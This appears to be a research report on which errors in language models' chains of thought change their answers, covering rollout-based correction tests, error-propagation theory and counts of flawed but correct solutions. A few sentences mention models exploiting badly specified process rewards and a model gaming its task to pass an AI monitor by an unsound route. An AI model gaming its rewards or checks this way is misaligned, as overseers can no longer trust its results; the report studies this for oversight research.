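# Which errors in a language model's reasoning change its answer, and should the harmless ones be penalised?

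## What it means for a reasoning error to matter

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from probabilities that depend on all the text before it. Most current models write out some working before they answer a problem. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, or a chain, and usually divide it into steps, each a sentence or a paragraph long. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) divides chains at blank lines, which gives dozens of steps in a model's ordinary mode and hundreds in a mode meant for long reasoning.

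A wrong step in a language model's reasoning may make its answer wrong, but the model may also correct the step a few lines later, never use it, or use it in a calculation that still gives the right result. Researchers therefore want to know which wrong steps change the answer, and whether developers should train models to avoid the ones that don't.

In this report, an error is a step that asserts something false or draws a conclusion that does not follow. Applying this definition takes further rules, such as those in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), in which physicists and AI models looked for errors in solutions to hard physics questions. Under those rules, a false equation is an error even if the solution later abandons the approach it belonged to, but trying an approach that fails or leaving out a derivation is not.

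### Correct the step, then let the model continue

Two errors at the same step of a model's reasoning can differ in whether they change its answer. Suppose a school buys 3 boxes of 12 pens at 2 dollars a pen, and the model is asked whether the bill exceeds 50 dollars. The 36 pens cost 72 dollars, so the correct answer is yes. If the model writes 3 × 12 = 34, it gets a bill of 68 dollars and still answers yes. If it writes 3 × 12 = 24, it gets a bill of 48 dollars and wrongly answers no.

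Researchers can test whether an error matters by keeping everything the model wrote before the faulty step, replacing that step with a correct version, and letting the model write the rest afresh. They then do the same with the error left in and compare the results. The model's output is partly random, so the same beginning can lead to different answers. For this reason, researchers sample many complete continuations, called rollouts, from each version and use the share that end in the right answer to estimate the chance of reaching it.

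In symbols, let *s* be the text before the step, and let *Q(s, a)* be the chance of a right final answer when the model continues from *s* followed by step *a*. For an erroneous step *e* with correct version *c*,

gain from correction = *Q(s, c)* − *Q(s, e)*.

An error is load-bearing if this gain is substantial and inert if it is about zero. The threshold for a substantial gain is a matter of choice. Du and colleagues, who study steps in general and not only errors, use a change of 0.1.

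Here are invented counts for the pens, with 50 rollouts from each point. The advantage in the fourth column is the chance after the step minus the chance just before it.

| The chain so far ends with | Right answers in 50 | Chance | Advantage of the step | Gain from correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet (just before the step) | 45 | 0.90 | | |
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 46 | 0.92 | +0.02 | |
| 3 × 12 = 34 | 44 | 0.88 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
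| 3 × 12 = 24 | 10 | 0.20 | −0.70 | 0.72 |

Writing 34 is inert here, while writing 24 is load-bearing. An error is *repaired* if later text corrects it, as in the 10 rollouts that reach the right answer after 24 by rewriting the product as 36. The slip to 34 is *absorbed*, because 68 and 72 give the same result when compared with 50. An error is *bypassed* if the model does not use it, for instance if it writes 34 but still states a bill of 72 dollars.

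Under this definition, whether an error matters depends on how likely it is to change the answer, not on whether it did in one particular chain. If the model writes 24 and then corrects it, the finished chain has a sound argument and the right answer. The slip still mattered, because four times in five it would have led to the wrong answer.

Du and colleagues calculate that a single comparison with 50 rollouts at each point reliably detects only gaps of at least about 0.28 when the chances are near one half, or about 0.17 when they are near one in ten. The fall from 45 to 44 is therefore noise, while the fall from 45 to 10 is real. Detecting a gap of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts at each point. A researcher who sees no effect with 50 rollouts can conclude that the error's effect is not large, but not that the error has no effect.

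Work on finding the causes of failure uses closely related tests. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, study groups of AI agents that work on a task together. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, with the earlier actions unchanged, turns failure into success. Their formulation also corrects the later actions, so, read literally, almost any first mistake would qualify. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, use a test closer to the pens test. They replace a step in a failed chain and let the model resample everything after it. They define the root cause as the earliest step for which some replacement leads to a right answer. Both definitions give a yes or a no, which is a problem because the model's output is random. A model that succeeds in 10 rollouts out of 50 with the error left in may well succeed once after an irrelevant edit.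 Comparing the chances of success with and without the error avoids this problem but takes more computation, and Zhu and colleagues already consider testing every step of a long chain too computationally demanding, even with their own method.

### Important steps, and the advantage of an error

Advantage is a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from scores. Du and colleagues take it as their measure of how important a step is:

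*A(s, a)* = *Q(s, a)* − *V(s)*,

where *V(s)* is the chance of success just before the step. It is tempting to read a list of important steps as a list of load-bearing errors, or the reverse, but the two come apart.

Many important steps are not errors. In one geometry chain that Du and colleagues measured, a self-check that uncovered a sign error raised the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct, from about 52% to about 94%. An answer can also depend on a step with a low advantage. The correct line 3 × 12 = 36 has an advantage of only 0.02 in the table, because the model was very likely to write it anyway. Du and colleagues describe a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any point in its chain. A step that works out one part of the expression is logically necessary, yet its advantage is zero. They do not regard this as a flaw, because seeing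 the step does not improve a prediction of the outcome.

Whether an advantage is positive or negative depends on which outcome is measured. Du and colleagues mostly count how often rollouts reach the same answer as the original chain, whether or not that answer is right. By that measure, the slip to 24 in a chain that ended in "no" has an advantage of +0.70, because it raises the chance of "no" from 0.10 to 0.80.

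Advantage can make a habitual error look unimportant, because it compares the error with the model's typical next step rather than with the corrected step. This is because *V(s)* averages over all the steps the model might have written next, including mistakes. In the table, the two comparisons give similar results, 0.70 and 0.72, because the model nearly always writes 36. A weaker model might write 24 nine times in ten and 36 otherwise, with the same chances of success afterwards. Its chance of success before the step would be 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.272. The advantage of writing 24 would then be 0.20 − 0.272 = −0.072, which is smaller in size than the threshold of 0.1, even though correcting the step would still raise the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.92.

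Du and colleagues prove a formula that brings the advantage closer to the gain from correction. Dividing the advantage by the probability that the model would have written something else gives the difference between this step and the average of its alternatives. For the weaker model that is −0.072 / 0.1 = −0.72, which matches the gain from correction, but only because the sole alternative in the example is the correct step. In a real chain the alternatives include other mistakes. Du and colleagues did not measure this version because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps are the same step.

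### A right answer without a valid argument

An error can matter to the argument as well as to the final answer. An argument-breaking error leaves the final answer without valid support in the chain of reasoning, whether or not the answer is right.

Yeadon and colleagues found a real case that resembles the pens example. A model had to count how many of a physical system's eigenvalues (characteristic numbers that the theory assigns to it) are below 14. It argued from a supposed symmetry that every nonzero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice. This is false, because the two values it treated as equal are about 11.79 and 11.85. The count was still right because both are below 14, just as the slip to 34 makes no difference with 50 dollars, but the model's reason for its count was invalid.

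It is harder to say whether the slip to 34 breaks its argument. A strict marker would say that nothing in the chain supports the "yes", because it depends on a bill of 68 dollars, which is false. A lenient marker would say that the method is sound and that every later inference still holds once the number is corrected. Yeadon and colleagues lean towards the lenient view. When they sort errors behind right answers, they separate numerical slips like this one from substantive failures of the argument. They label the substantive failures "load-bearing", meaning that the written argument depends on them, which is different from lowering the model's chance of a right answer. Both markers would agree that a false remark about the history of the ballpoint pen, which the model never used, would not break the argument.

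The first error in a solution also may not be the one that changes its answer. Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an example in which a solution starts a falling body from twice the stated height at step 2, then makes a separate mistake at step 7 that determines the number it reports. The annotators were to mark step 2. Yeadon and colleagues chose this rule because judging which step was causally responsible would have been less reliable. Annotators can identify whether and where a chain is unsound in this way, but someone has to run the continuations to find the effect on the answer.

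### Why no error is inert in itself

If the school instead wanted the exact bill, the slip to 34 would matter even though the faulty step is the same, because 68 would be as wrong as 48.

The result depends just as much on which model continues the chain. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, point out that a very capable model can succeed from almost any step, good or bad, so its success rate hardly distinguishes between them. A very weak model fails from both, so its success rate is just as uninformative. An error can therefore appear to have no effect in a test either because the model would recover from it or because the model would have failed anyway. Du and colleagues caution that success rates measured with one model need not apply to another. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that planted errors affect the answer more often on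 tasks that are harder for the model.

Whether an error matters also depends on the other errors in the chain. If the model has also misread the price as 3 dollars, 24 pens cost 72 dollars, which is the right bill, and correcting only the multiplication would change it to 108 dollars, which is wrong. If the model has instead misread the price as 1 dollar and is again deciding whether the bill exceeds 50 dollars, it wrongly answers "no" with either 24 or 36 pens. Correcting the multiplication then doesn't fix the answer unless the model also notices the misread price.

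Whether an error is "inert" depends on the outcome that someone chose to measure. The slip to 34 doesn't change the yes-or-no answer about the budget, but a clerk who copies the number of pens into the stock list will record the wrong number.

### Who needs the distinction

Developers who train models face this question when they decide what to reward. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides the scores used for reasoning into three broad categories, including outcome rewards and process rewards. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and is typically 1 if a checker accepts it and 0 if not. It is easy to compute wherever such a checker exists, but it doesn't show which step caused the success or failure. A process reward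 adds up scores for the individual steps. It gives more detailed feedback, but it is harder to collect, and a badly specified one is easier for the model to exploit.

The step scores usually come from a second model, called a process reward model or step grader. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early version. People labelled the steps of mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the grader learned from these labels to predict whether each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of the probabilities for its steps, so a single step that looked false lowered the score of the whole solution. Setlur and colleagues would instead score a step by its advantage, because they think a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds an answer.

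Whether a harmless error is penalised depends on what the designers decided a step score should measure. In the pens example, an outcome reward gives the chain with 34 full marks, and training tends to make the whole chain more likely, including the false multiplication. A grader that scores correctness should mark down the slip to 34 just as it marks down the slip to 24. A grader that scores progress, using the figures in the table, would take off 0.02 for the slip to 34 and 0.70 for the slip to 24.

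A flawed positive is a solution with a correct final answer and at least one invalid step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, reported these solutions separately from wrong answers because checking the final answer filters out the wrong answers but not the flawed solutions. Lightman and colleagues noted that automatic grading counts flawed positives as correct. These errors matter more in a proof, where the user wants the argument itself and there may be no separate answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, observe that models trained on final answers still often produce invalid proofs.

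Errors that training on answers ignores can still matter to people who read the chains. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a student, who needs correct steps as well as a correct result. AI systems read chains too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that it is now typical for one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that such overseers may need to detect mistakes, among other things. A monitor that looks only for errors that change the answer will pass the faulty eigenvalue argument. Yeadon and colleagues regard this case as the most important for oversight, because a model that games its task can also reach an acceptable result by an unsound route.

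## Theory: when errors grow, fade or vanish

Suppose a model makes an error at each step with probability *e*, and any error ruins the answer. A chain of *n* steps then gives the right answer with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* = 0.02, the chance of success is about 82% for 10 steps but only about 13% for 100. To succeed nine times in ten over 100 steps, the model could make only about one error per thousand steps. If every error makes the answer wrong, as this calculation assumes, long chains are very unlikely to succeed.

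The formula assumes that errors strike independently and at a constant rate, that the answer needs every step, and that the model never repairs anything. Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, use a product of the same kind, though they let the chance of a good step fall as the chain gets longer. They count a solution as correct only if every step comes close enough to an ideal one, so a solution that slips and recovers has failed by their standard. Their product gives the chance of a flawless chain, which is lower than the chance of a right answer whenever some flawed chains end well:

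P(right answer) = P(no error) + P(some error) × P(right answer despite an error).

The simple formula sets the share of flawed chains that still reach the right answer to zero. If that share were half, the success rate over 100 steps would be 57% instead of 13%.

### Errors come in clusters

The assumption of independence also makes a large difference. If a model errs at 1% of steps on four problems in five, and at 12% of steps on the fifth, harder problem, its average error rate is 3.2%. With that average, the formula gives a 4% chance of a flawless chain of 100 steps. The true figure is about 29%, because most errors fall in chains that already contain others.

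Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured how far errors cluster in practice. They gave twelve models, released in 2024 and 2025, tasks that require tracking an exact state through many operations, such as rearranging a list by a series of swaps. A step was about three times as likely to contain an error if the step before it did:

| Previous step | Chance of an error at this step | 95% confidence interval |
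|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.031 | 0.028 to 0.034 |
| Erroneous | 0.089 | 0.082 to 0.096 |

Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that errors propagate, but the pattern can also appear when no error influences the next. The imaginary model above, whose errors are independent within each problem, errs at about 3% of steps after a correct step and about 9% of steps after an error. Differences in difficulty between problems are enough to produce the pattern. A difference in error rate between early and late steps is also enough, and Guo and colleagues themselves argue that the rate rises along the chain.

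The 0.089 is easier to read as the rate of new errors, and should not be mistaken for the chance that an error survives to the next step. In a sample of 2,847 failed chains, the most common failure was a single misplaced element that later steps carried along. An element stays misplaced until the model corrects it, so counting inherited errors would probably give a rate much nearer to 1. If the figure covers only new errors, it doesn't measure how often the model corrects them.

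For the rising error rate, Guo and colleagues fit a straight line. Their illustrative values for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, put the chance of an error at step *d* at 0.020 + 0.001*d*. The chance of a flawless chain of *m* steps is then at most

exp(−0.020*m* − 0.001*m*(*m* + 1)/2).

At 50 steps this is about 10%, compared with 36% if the rate had stayed at 0.02. The bound does not assume independence, because it uses only the error rates at steps with no earlier errors. But Guo and colleagues estimated the two numbers from how accuracy falls with puzzle length, not by counting first errors. The good fit between the curve and the accuracies is therefore weak evidence that first errors become more frequent in this way.

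These tasks nearly satisfy the assumption that every error is fatal, and Guo and colleagues restrict their theory to them. They make no such prediction for open-ended writing or approximate reasoning, and note that most school-level word problems need too few steps for the effect to show. Even in the swapping puzzles, a model that miscopies a list but still chooses the right swaps passes, because the grader applies those swaps to the true starting list and ignores the intermediate lists the model wrote down.

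### What repair does to the arithmetic

Now let the model repair its errors. At each step, a chain with no outstanding error acquires one with probability *e*, and if there is an outstanding error, the model corrects it with probability *r*. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an error is outstanding after *t* steps. Then

*p*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *r*) *p*(*t*) + *e* (1 − *p*(*t*)).

In the long run *p* settles at the value where new errors and repairs balance, *e*(1 − *p*) = *rp*, which gives

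*p* = *e* / (*e* + *r*).

With *e* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.2, an error is outstanding about 9% of the time. A 100-step chain therefore has about a 91% chance of ending with no outstanding error, compared with 13% under the simple formula. Lengthening the chain to 1,000 steps hardly changes this chance. Still, 87% of 100-step chains contain at least one error. About 85% of the chains that end with no outstanding error contain an error that the model repaired.

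The model also shows how the gain from correcting an error depends on where the error occurs. Take two copies of a chain with *m* steps left, one with an outstanding error and one without, and suppose that the answer is right exactly when no error is outstanding at the end. The difference between their chances of success is

(1 − *e* − *r*)ᵐ,

or 0.78ᵐ with the numbers above. An error one step from the end costs 78 percentage points. With ten steps left it costs about 8, which is below the threshold of 0.1 that Du and colleagues use for an important step. The same kind of slip is thus load-bearing late in the chain and inert early on, simply because the model has had more chances to catch the early one.

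All of this depends on *r* being the same for every error, which is unlikely. A model can easily notice a sum that contradicts an earlier line, but a misread question may not conflict with anything later in the chain. Suppose that half of all errors have a repair rate of 0.4 and the other half are never repaired. The average repair rate is still 0.2, but the chance of ending a 100-step chain without an outstanding error drops from 91% to about 36%, because the errors that are never repaired accumulate as in the first formula. A measured average, such as the recovery rate in experiments that insert errors into chains, can therefore make long chains look much more reliable than they are.

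### Small deviations that grow or shrink

Both models so far treat an error as present or absent. In numerical work an error also has a size, and later steps change it. Suppose each step multiplies the deviation it inherits by *L* and adds a fresh deviation *d*. After *n* steps the total is

*d*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹).

| Multiplier *L* | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
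| 0.5 | 1.9*d* | 2.0*d* | 2.0*d* |
| 1 | 5*d* | 10*d* | 20*d* |
| 1.5 | 13*d* | 113*d* | about 6,650*d* |

With *L* = 0.5, old deviations shrink and the total never exceeds 2*d*. After 20 steps, the last step accounts for half of the total. With *L* = 1, deviations add up, as in a running total. With *L* = 1.5, they grow exponentially, and the first step accounts for a third of the total after 20 steps. So early errors matter most when a calculation amplifies deviations, and late errors when it damps them, as in the repair model.

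Some methods shrink errors by design. One way to find the square root of 2 is to average a guess with 2 divided by that guess, then repeat. Starting from 1.5, the next guess should be about 1.417. If the model writes 1.6 instead and doesn't correct the error, the following two rounds still give 1.425 and 1.41425, very close to the true value of about 1.41421.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, turn this idea into a general theory. They describe a chain as a series of smaller questions. A *chain rule* produces each question from the original problem and the earlier questions and answers, and an *answer map* answers it. To work out 7 × 26, for instance, the rule might ask for 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, and finally 140 + 42 = 182. Let *f* be the model's answer map and *g* the true one. Let *q_f* be the final question that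 the model reaches by following its own answers, and *q_g* the one it would have reached with true answers throughout. The model's expected loss (its average penalty for wrong final answers) is at most the sum of two parts:

- the trajectory-mismatch risk, which is the average loss between *f*(*q_f*) and *f*(*q_g*);
- the oracle-trajectory risk, which is the average loss between *f*(*q_g*) and *g*(*q_g*).

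If the model writes 7 × 2 = 15 but does everything else correctly, it ends by adding 150 and 42 and answers 192. It would have added 140 and 42 correctly, so the whole deviation of 10 is trajectory mismatch. If instead its only error is in the last step, where it writes 140 + 42 = 172, the whole deviation is oracle-trajectory risk, the loss that would remain if someone corrected every step but the last. The sum of the two is only an upper limit, because errors that cancel each other still count in full. A model that writes 7 × 2 = 15 and also adds 10 too few at the end gets the right answer, 182, yet each part equals 10.

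Zhang and colleagues call a function stable if a change in its inputs can change its output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. They write this multiple as λ for the loss, φ for the model's answer map and δ for each step of the chain rule. They prove that if any one of the three has no such limit, the mismatch can be as large as the loss allows, even when the model's answer to every question is arbitrarily close to the truth. The answer map may give very different answers to two nearly identical questions. The chain rule may choose a different next question because of a tiny difference in one answer. Or the loss may give the full penalty to any deviation, as right-or-wrong marking does when answers can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

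When all three limits exist, Theorem 2 bounds the mismatch for a chain of *K* questions:

trajectory-mismatch risk ≤ ½ λφδ × α(*K*, φ, δ) × *D*,

where *D* is the largest distance between the model's answer and the true answer to any single question. The amplification factor α comes from following a deviation round the loop. A deviation in a question grows by at most a factor φ when the model answers it, the model's own inaccuracy adds up to *D*, and the chain rule multiplies the result by at most δ when it forms the next question. If φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1, α is therefore the sum from the start of this section on deviations, with *L* = φδ and *K* − 1 terms. It stays bounded when φδ is below 1, grows in proportion to the number of steps when φδ equals 1, and grows exponentially above that.

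In the remaining case, with φ below 1 and δ above 1, the deviation can grow even when φδ is below 1. With φ = 0.5, δ = 1.5 and 11 questions, φδ is 0.75, but the correct growth factor is about 45, and each further question multiplies it by 1.5. The simple sum wrongly gives a factor of 3.8. The deviation grows because a chain rule can build a new question directly from an earlier question, without using the answer. A misread condition spreads this way when the model copies it from one subquestion to the next. The model's answers may be insensitive to small changes in the question, but this doesn't shrink a deviation that never passes through an answer.

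Theorem 3 shows that the bound cannot be improved, because for every choice of the three limits there is a case that reaches it. In that case, all the model's intermediate errors have the same size and direction. Real errors may partly cancel. With *L* = 1, a hundred errors of size *d* with random signs typically add up to about 10*d*, compared with 100*d* in the worst case. The factor therefore gives the maximum damage but doesn't estimate the usual damage. The theory also assumes a deterministic model and a fixed number of steps, whereas a real model may add steps when it finds a mistake.

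A single multiplier for a whole calculation can hide the fact that errors behave differently in different directions. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) show this for a much simpler system in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* They train a small network to imitate gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate through many small corrections, and then let it run for more steps than it saw in training. The estimate is a list of numbers, and each step stretches or shrinks it by different factors in different directions, called the eigenvalues of the update. Along a direction with eigenvalue *L*, the estimate follows the same sum as before, with a constant input in place of *d*. If *L* is 1, the estimate drifts steadily and the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. If the absolute value of *L* is greater than 1, the error grows exponentially.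 Neither happens if the problem supplies no input in that direction, so an unstable update can run indefinitely without its instability showing.

Takanami and Pehlevan also find that more training can make long runs worse. When each problem came with few examples, adding worked steps to the training data first changed the error's growth from quadratic to exponential. With still more steps, the error became bounded, and finally the network learned the right update. Networks closer to those in language models showed the same rise and fall, but their multiplier can change from step to step, which makes it harder to give a real chain a single value of *L*.

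### Operations that hide an error

Damping makes a deviation smaller, but some operations remove it altogether. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LogiNumSynth*, generated problems that combine logical rules with arithmetic and compared each model's steps with the correct ones. In one chain, a model wrote 26047 where the correct value was 25913. The last step then took the smaller of two numbers:

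min(88 × 26047 − 96, −69) = −69.

Multiplying by 88 increased the error from 134 to 11,792, but taking the minimum then removed it. Any positive whole number in place of 26047 would have given the same answer. An error can therefore grow without affecting the answer, because it matters only if later operations still give different results for the wrong value and the right one. In the pens example, the comparison with 50 dollars also removes the error, because every count from 26 upwards gives "yes".

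Software testers have studied this effect for decades, because it lets faulty programs pass their tests. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, list three conditions for a fault to show: the program must execute the faulty code, the code must put a wrong value into the program's data, and that value must reach the output. They call a wrong value that never reaches the output "cancelled".

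*PIE* (Voas, 1992) introduced a technique for estimating the chances of propagation, infection and execution, the three events that give it its name. As Voas and Miller describe it, the tester estimates the chance of execution by running the program on random inputs and counting how often it reaches a given line. To estimate infection, the tester alters the line and counts how often the data change. If 345 of 1,000 executions leave different data, the estimate is 0.345. To estimate propagation, the tester halts the program just after the line, puts a random value into a variable and lets the program continue. If the output changes in 3 runs out of 10, the estimate is 0.3.

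An error in a reasoning chain corresponds to a program whose data are already wrong, so the only open question is whether the error propagates to the answer. Replacing a step and letting the model continue closely resembles the propagation test for programs. The main difference is that a program uses whatever value is stored, while a language model may detect that the value is wrong or recompute it.

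Ibias, Hierons and Núñez cite earlier work by Masri and colleagues in which, for 13% of the programs examined, at least 60% of the tests hid an error in this way. Whether a check catches such an error depends on where the check is placed. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* that a check can miss a fault if it has no access to the wrong value, or if the value is no longer wrong at that point. An outcome reward checks only the end of a chain, so it misses the slip to 26047, which a step grader could still catch. Voas and Miller advise programmers to make each part of a program return more of its internal data so that fewer faults stay hidden. In the pens example, the equivalent would be to ask for the bill as well as the "yes".

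One can also estimate how readily an operation hides errors from the amount of information it discards. Clark and Hierons proposed such a measure in *Squeeziness* (2012). For a function that turns inputs *I* into outputs *O*, *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) gives it as

squeeziness = *H*(*I*) − *H*(*O*),

where *H* is entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain a value is. Suppose the number of pens is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 64, which is 6 bits of uncertainty. Doubling the number to get the bill loses nothing, because every count gives a different bill, so its squeeziness is 0. Asking whether the bill exceeds 50 dollars leaves only about 1 bit and has a squeeziness of about 5.

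In programs, Clark and Hierons found a strong correlation between squeeziness and the chance that two different inputs give the same output. Clark's *An Analysis of the Relationship between Conditional Entropy and Failed Error Propagation* reports a study of 20 programs and more than 7 million test cases, in which two related measures had rank correlations of 0.699 (for single statements) and 0.956 with the hiding of errors. However, *Normalised squeeziness and failed error propagation* (Clark, Hierons and Patel, 2019) showed that the original measure is unsuitable for comparing programs with different sets of inputs, and proposed a normalised version. Patel, Hierons and Clark (2021) found that this version, calculated for a whole program, also correlates strongly with the hiding of errors.

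Squeeziness also ignores the size of an error, which matters for chains of thought because a model's slips are often small. Asking whether the number of pens is odd reduces 6 bits to 1, as does asking whether the bill exceeds 50 dollars, so the two questions have almost the same squeeziness. In both cases, a wrong count drawn at random leaves the answer unchanged about half the time. But an error of one pen always changes whether the count is odd, while it changes whether the bill exceeds 50 dollars only if it moves the count from 25 to 26 or from 26 to 25.

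### From rates to a single error

None of these models can distinguish the slip to 34 from the slip to 24 in the pens example using only rates and multipliers. Both slips would have the same rates *e* and *r*, the price doubles both deviations, and both totals are then compared with 50 dollars. The main difference is that 34 is on the same side of the boundary as the right count and 24 is not, and no average over errors captures this.

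For a short calculation, one can find such a boundary by working through the remaining steps, but this isn't possible for much of what models write. The theorems of Zhang and colleagues require a distance between a wrong answer and the right one. That distance is easy to define for 192 and 182, but much harder for a false claim such as the supposed symmetry in the eigenvalue argument.

The theories also assume that we know which earlier results each step uses. A written chain does not show this reliably, because a model may state a value and then not use it. An average repair rate also does not show whether the model would notice a particular mistake. To find out, a researcher must sample rollouts, which already give the gain from correction without the formulas.

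## Counting errors in solutions that reach the right answer

Researchers can look for harmless errors without running a model again by having experts check solutions that reached the right answer for false steps. The share of these solutions with a false step ranges from under 1% to more than half. Harder problems produce more of these errors, but researchers also differ in what they count as an error.

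### From school arithmetic to olympiad problems

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains an early count of this kind. Twelve open models wrote solutions to problems from four collections, and annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution, if they found one.

| Problem set | Right answers read | With an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
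| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Solution length explains little of this rise. Solutions had about five steps on GSM8K and about eight on Omni-MATH. If the error rate per step had stayed at its GSM8K level, the extra steps would have raised the share for Omni-MATH to only about 5%.

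The annotators' rules probably matter more. Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity, so a solution could count as flawed without containing a false statement. They also had up to five annotators judge each solution, and discarded the about 30% on which no three gave the same verdict. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators all agreed on 80% of the solutions eventually labelled clean, but on only 48% of those labelled flawed. Doubtful steps may therefore have been more common in the discarded solutions than in those they kept.

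### Slips and shortcuts in newer models

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses engineering problems that a program generates together with full solutions. The 2026 version tests eleven models, most of them released that year. A script recalculates the arithmetic that each model writes out. It flagged at least one calculation in 0.6% of the right answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and in 23.2% of those from Qwen3-235B-2507, with the other nine models in between. An expert checked 189 of the flags and confirmed 171. Some of the difference between models arises because the script can only check calculations that a model writes down, and it could read about three per response from the DeepSeek model and about ten from the Qwen model.

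To see what the script missed, Gull and colleagues had fifteen experts label every step of 300 solutions by five other models. The experts found 178 wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer, and 175 of these were calculation slips. An answer counts as right if it is within 0.2% of the true value, so some slips don't affect the mark. For instance, the script flags a line that gives 0.95300 where the correct value is 0.95263. This 0.04% error would still let the answer pass, as long as later steps did not enlarge it.

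Conceptual errors were so rare behind these right answers that Gull and colleagues planted 60. One faulty step gives a channel's hydraulic radius as its wetted perimeter divided by its area, which is upside down, but then divides the area by the perimeter and gets the right number. The script caught none of the 60, and four language models acting as judges caught at most about a third. The range from 0.6% to 23.2% therefore covers only arithmetic errors.

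The kinds of error differ between tasks. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), most of the main errors that human annotators found in flawed olympiad solutions were logical fallacies and guesses.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counts shortcuts instead of false steps. A model takes a shortcut when it guesses, searches or extrapolates from a few cases on a question meant to test a derivation. A panel of language models, calibrated on 300 solutions labelled by scientists with doctorates, found shortcuts behind 8.2% of the right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model. Across all solutions, right or wrong, the share with a shortcut rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on the hardest set.

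A shortcut need not contain an error. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the question was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the final multiplication proves the answer, and the solution contains no false step.

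Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. With those error rates, however, the panel would overstate the share of solutions with shortcuts whenever the true share is below about 30%. The panel clearly wrongly flags a smaller share of clean solutions on easy problems, where it flagged only 2.2% of all solutions. But the low rates for strong models on hard problems may not be lower bounds.

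*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports unsound reasoning behind 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The 32 questions were chosen because another model had reached the right answers only through unsound reasoning. Stronger models can therefore also reach right answers this way, but we can't infer from these rates how often they do so on ordinary questions.

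### What the errors did in 237 physics solutions

We can learn little from these counts about how the errors affected the argument. Yeadon and colleagues studied those effects directly, using physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. They kept questions that had an exact answer, needed no image and took several steps of reasoning. Three frontier models of early to mid 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each wrote one solution, in numbered steps, to each of 79 of these questions, for 237 solutions in total. The models made all the errors themselves.

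Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, judging whether the final answer was right and identifying the first step, if any, that contained a false statement. Separately, two AI models labelled all 237 through a debate. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 challenged it and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also produced its own label, and Claude then gave a final verdict. The lead author settled disagreements without knowing which label came from the physicists and which from the models.

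For 95.6% of the solutions they both labelled, the physicists and the AI models agreed on whether the final answer was right, and for 79.3% they agreed on whether the solution contained an error. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance. In a pilot with six human annotators, pairs agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time, or 64% if a difference of one step counted as agreement.

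In the final labels, 83 solutions had a wrong answer and 154 had a right one. Of those 154, 24 (15.6%) contained an error. This is far below the 51.8% for Omni-MATH, but we can't attribute the whole difference to the newer models, because the subject was different and Yeadon and colleagues did not count a missing derivation as an error.

They sorted the 24 errors by their role in the solution:

- Eight were in an attempt that the model abandoned, or the model corrected them before its conclusion. One solution claimed that a quantum channel had a Choi rank (the number of operators needed to describe it) of one. Several steps later it calculated the rank correctly and returned to the right bound.
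- Seven were in supplementary claims that the answer did not need. One solution misdescribed the phase of a wave leaving a slab of material, but the question asked only for the wave's amplitude.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic errors that later steps absorbed. In one, the same wrong factor, equal to either 1 or −1, entered two sums that the model then multiplied together, so it cancelled.
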